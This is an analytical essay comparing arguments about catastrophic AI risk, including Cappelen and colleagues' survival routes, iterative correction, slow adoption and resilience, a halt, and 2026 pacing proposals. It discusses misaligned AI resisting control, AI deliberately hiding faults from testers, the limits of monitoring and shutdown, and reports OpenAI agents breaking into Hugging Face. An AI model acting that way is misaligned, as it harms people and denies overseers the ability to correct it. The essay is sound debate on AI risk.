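Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety device stops it, nobody is alarmed, and companies carry on until a stronger AI gets past the device in 2040 and destroys humanity. If the device had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. They conclude that safety researchers should prepare to use accidents and near misses to secure bans. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they don't support causing accidents.

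The third route doesn't require an AI to love people. The AI might care only about mathematics, or leave for another planet. But companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, which already sets the AI against some people. Most goals also require energy and materials that people use, and an AI has reason to resist anyone who tries to control it. Even an AI that left would solve the problem only briefly, because its makers would build another that stayed and worked.

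The philosopher Rory Svarc objects that conflicting goals need not end in destruction, since countries have such conflicts all the time without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because each can do the others serious harm, and that people might have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. That is a good answer for such an AI, but Svarc's comparison still applies to one only somewhat stronger than the people around it.

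Detection and shutdown could involve tools that read an AI's internal activity, lie detectors for AI, and a reliable off switch. Cappelen and colleagues object that each safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or code, and that small risks add up. If the safeguards have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally each year, the risk rises from about 5% over 50 years to 86% over 2,000 years.

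The total risk would be much smaller if AI also helped to improve the safeguards. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every ten years, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving forever, because the later risks become too small to matter. Cappelen and colleagues expect a bumpier course, in which each new ability brings a dangerous period before the safeguards catch up. They also think that companies with perfectly safe AI would keep making it more powerful until it was no longer safe. Both points are plausible, but the chance of survival depends on how large the risk would be in the dangerous periods, which neither point establishes.

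### Multiplying the chances of failure

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that each route works if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the chances of failure. If each route has a 30% chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table shows how much each route contributes.

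| How it ends | If each route has a 30% chance | If each route has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits save humanity | 30% | 10% |
| A ban does | 21% | 9% |
| Harmless goals do | 15% | 8% |
| Detection and shutdown do | 10% | 7% |
| Catastrophe | 24% | 66% |

At 50% each, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. Someone who gives every route 90% is nine times as hopeful about each as someone who gives it 10%, but their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 6,561. (The paper says that their estimates of survival differ by this factor, but that is a slip. The chances of survival are about 99.99% and 34%.)

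Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that technical limits or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must also be more than 75% sure that people would survive such AI if it arrived. They think the objections to relying on harmless goals or reliable shutdown make that confidence hard to justify.

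However, Bentham's Bulldog used the same kind of calculation to get 2.6%, so the method doesn't favour either side. Harms pointed out that the failures in that estimate are connected. A world that has failed to agree on a ban may also be one in which companies rush their safety tests. The answer will be too low if each route is given the chance it would have in ordinary circumstances.

The answer can also be too high if the list leaves out a route. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests a fifth, in which many superintelligent AIs exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. If this route also has a 30% chance of succeeding, the probability of catastrophe falls from 24% to 17%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The friend could stay away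 for other reasons, but illness, a better party and a missing babysitter probably cover most of them.

They also give a simple argument for having many AIs. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might control about 30% of the world's resources and keep people alive. The argument fails if the AIs fight, or if a few misaligned ones could kill everyone. It also assumes that some will be aligned, but AIs trained in similar ways may all have the same fault.

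Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize expect developers to give AI acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on human control and on having decades to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, because they think the other routes would almost certainly fail.

### Repeated correction and the first try

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars, planes and electricity safe, by releasing each before it was safe, seeing what went wrong and improving the next version. They point out that OpenAI's language models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a general solution to alignment.

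Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can correct a misaligned AI only until it is able to overpower humanity, because after that it would kill them. Engineers can test their methods only on weaker systems, and those methods must then work "on the first try" on a system strong enough to win. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point by noting that people could invent cars first and seatbelts later because early car crashes didn't kill everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who hold this view consider the mistake irreversible, since nobody could regain control of a misaligned superintelligence or change its goals.

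Barnett and colleagues don't dispute that some AI could be too strong to correct. Like Kraus, they ask why there should be a sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which it can sometimes resist people but people can still find and correct its faults. They also imagine scientists using genetic engineering to breed ever more intelligent humans. After many generations, these humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have had plenty of time to notice if something was going wrong.

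The main factual dispute is over how long AI will stay in a middle stage between harmless and unstoppable. Suppose a new kind of AI has a 50% chance of a fatal fault, and each round of release and correction halves the remaining risk. If a round takes six months and the middle stage lasts five years, developers get ten rounds and reduce the risk to about 0.05%. If the stage lasts only six months, they get one round and the risk is still 25%. Someone can agree with Barnett and colleagues that there will be a middle stage and still think it will be too short for enough corrections.

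Their examples don't show that it will be long. A generation of genetically engineered humans takes twenty years or more to grow up, while AI companies release new models every few months. Microsoft has existed for half a century, and it is made up of people who would refuse to help it destroy humanity.

AI seems to have entered the middle stage already. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were harmful but far from unstoppable. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026 and paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This supports the claim that dangerous behaviour can show up while people can still correct it, but it doesn't show how much time is left.

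Time also helps only if the faults are visible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to young dragons that people try to enslave, and say the dragons will turn on their masters once they are big enough, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. That is true, but hidden faults are still a real problem. If 10 of the 50 percentage points of risk come from faults that an AI deliberately hides, ten rounds of correction still leave a risk of about 10%. The optimists' route therefore needs a long middle stage and some way of finding faults that don't appear in ordinary use.

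### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have plenty of time because a new AI ability isn't dangerous or useful until someone puts it to work, which they expect to take decades in important fields. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason they give is safety. In tests by the health software company Epic, its tool for predicting sepsis seemed to work well, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

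Narayanan and Kapoor believe this caution also protects people against misaligned AI. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it. No one would put such a system in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem, and say developers have advantages in working on it, such as being able to inspect the system from the inside.

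Since some harm will happen anyway, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building up knowledge, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts in government
- defences that are useful whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
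- spreading AI widely, through competition and models that anyone can download

They admit that the measures in the last group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and say governments should be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

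*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in the summer of 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. One study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, even though hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also doubts that companies will insist on reliability before deploying AI, since xAI put Grok back into service soon after the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it questions.

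These figures count people who use AI at all, which isn't the same as relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed, because people had taken up AI with unprecedented speed but it had not yet visibly affected the economy as a whole. The lack of a visible effect could mean that adoption is slow, or it could be the start of a J-curve, in which productivity stalls while firms reorganise and then rises quickly.

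The average rate of AI adoption may not matter much to the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive users to be AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and want it to speed up their research, so caution in hospitals wouldn't slow them down. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same applies to an AI that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

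The two groups also disagree about how much control can achieve. The AI Futures Project thinks auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better. For AI beyond that level, it compares the problem to espionage. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but a spy agency that wants your data will get it some other way. The CIA has excellent computer security and still has to worry that its own staff are working for Russia. Similarly, people can't use AI to defend themselves against hostile AI if their own AI is misaligned too.

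Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience is about misuse by people. For years, free programs have been far better at finding flaws in software than any unaided human. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies defend themselves in the same way, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people using AI's advice to make a virus. These measures would be useful even if AI never became superintelligent, but they would be less effective against an AI that could find a new way round each defence.

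Resilience also depends on governments, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay calls the American government's efforts so far "underwhelming". Governments have neither built resilience nor agreed on a global treaty, though resilience would require much less of them.

### A halt and much more time

Yudkowsky and Soares also see a path to a good outcome. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity can "hit the brakes" on AI and, with "a lot more time", could put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely. They describe themselves as more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies. They think the future is likely to be wonderful for everyone if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

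Cappelen and colleagues ask in *AI Survival Stories* whether a ban could protect people for thousands of years, but Yudkowsky and Soares need one that lasts only until researchers have solved alignment. Their path still has two difficult stages. Governments must stop everyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and researchers must use that time to learn how to build it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares have explained in detail why the halt is necessary, but nobody can yet describe the science that would make it safe to end. A critic could fairly say that their hope for the second stage is no better supported than an optimist's hope for the present course. They can answer that if researchers failed to solve alignment during a halt, people would still be alive to keep trying.

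The usual objection to a halt is that governments will never agree to one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that knowledge of how to build capable AI is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep making it easier to build. Suppose the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI halves every year. Inspectors who at first had to monitor only sites with 100,000 advanced chips would have to monitor sites with about 100 chips ten years later. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is very hard to make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Cappelen and colleagues see some promise in monitoring the specialised chips used to train large models, because these chips are scarce and very difficult to manufacture. Both arguments have some force, since chips are a bottleneck today but may become a weaker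 one.

Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about a more modest agreement, a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. These estimates were unwelcome to Alexander because his movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty.

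He discounts the figures for two reasons. Developers have tested these systems mainly on questions such as who will win an election, not on long-term, society-wide and very strange events, and AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. These are good reasons to allow for a large error, but not to think that the error is in his favour. The experts also succeeded mostly at predicting AI's capabilities, whereas this question is about diplomacy.

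If a ban has a 2% chance instead of 30% and the other three routes keep their 30%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 24% to about 34%. But the forecasts covered only one kind of treaty, and there are other ways to restrict AI. They also reflect current conditions, which campaigners hope to change. Even a 2% chance could be worth a lot of effort. If a treaty would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, a 2% chance of getting one lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which amounts to about 24 million lives saved on average in a world of eight billion people. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has an even stronger reason to try, but can't also claim that the treaty is likely to succeed.

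### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals made in 2026 fall between continuing AI development as before and stopping it. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

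As Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter asks for mechanisms that would let companies and countries coordinate a slowdown later. It doesn't call for one now. That makes it easy to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the companies would accept a slowdown. It is better evidence that their employees expect automated research to make AI advance much faster soon.

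The mechanisms matter because the companies are in what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but whatever the others do, each does better by racing. A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because each company can break it in secret. If they could check one another's data centres, each could agree to slow down only for as long as the others did.

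The July break-in also affected Altman, who has long favoured fast development. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself. Cappelen and colleagues describe roughly this mechanism, in which an accident changes what powerful people will consider, although in this case it led to talk of pacing and not to a ban.

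In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require frontier AI companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block training it considered too risky. When a company had a much stronger model, it would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

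The wait is meant to lengthen the middle stage rather than predict its length. It would give testers time to find faults in each model before the model could pass them on to its successor, which the optimists' method of repeated correction requires. But 60 to 90 days is shorter than the 3.6 months that METR found AI time horizons take to double, and far shorter than the decades Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The wait would also do little about a fault that an AI could hide for three months.

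Amodei would need legislators to act quickly, but his *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford inspections and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But parts of the plan, such as the compulsory wait, would hurt whichever company had the strongest model most, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei's motives also don't affect whether the wait would reduce the risk. Legislators could address much of Sacks's concern by applying the rules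 only to the most capable models and having people with no stake in the companies decide which models those are.

Kapoor and Narayanan object more broadly to measures of this kind. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, if it falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these conditions it meets, the stronger its justification must be. A power to block training is precautionary, but Amodei wants Congress to grant it through ordinary legislation. Whether it falls on those directly responsible depends on the danger. If a terrorist misuses a model, the company that built it is only indirectly responsible, but if the model itself breaks into other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did, the company is the obvious one to restrain.
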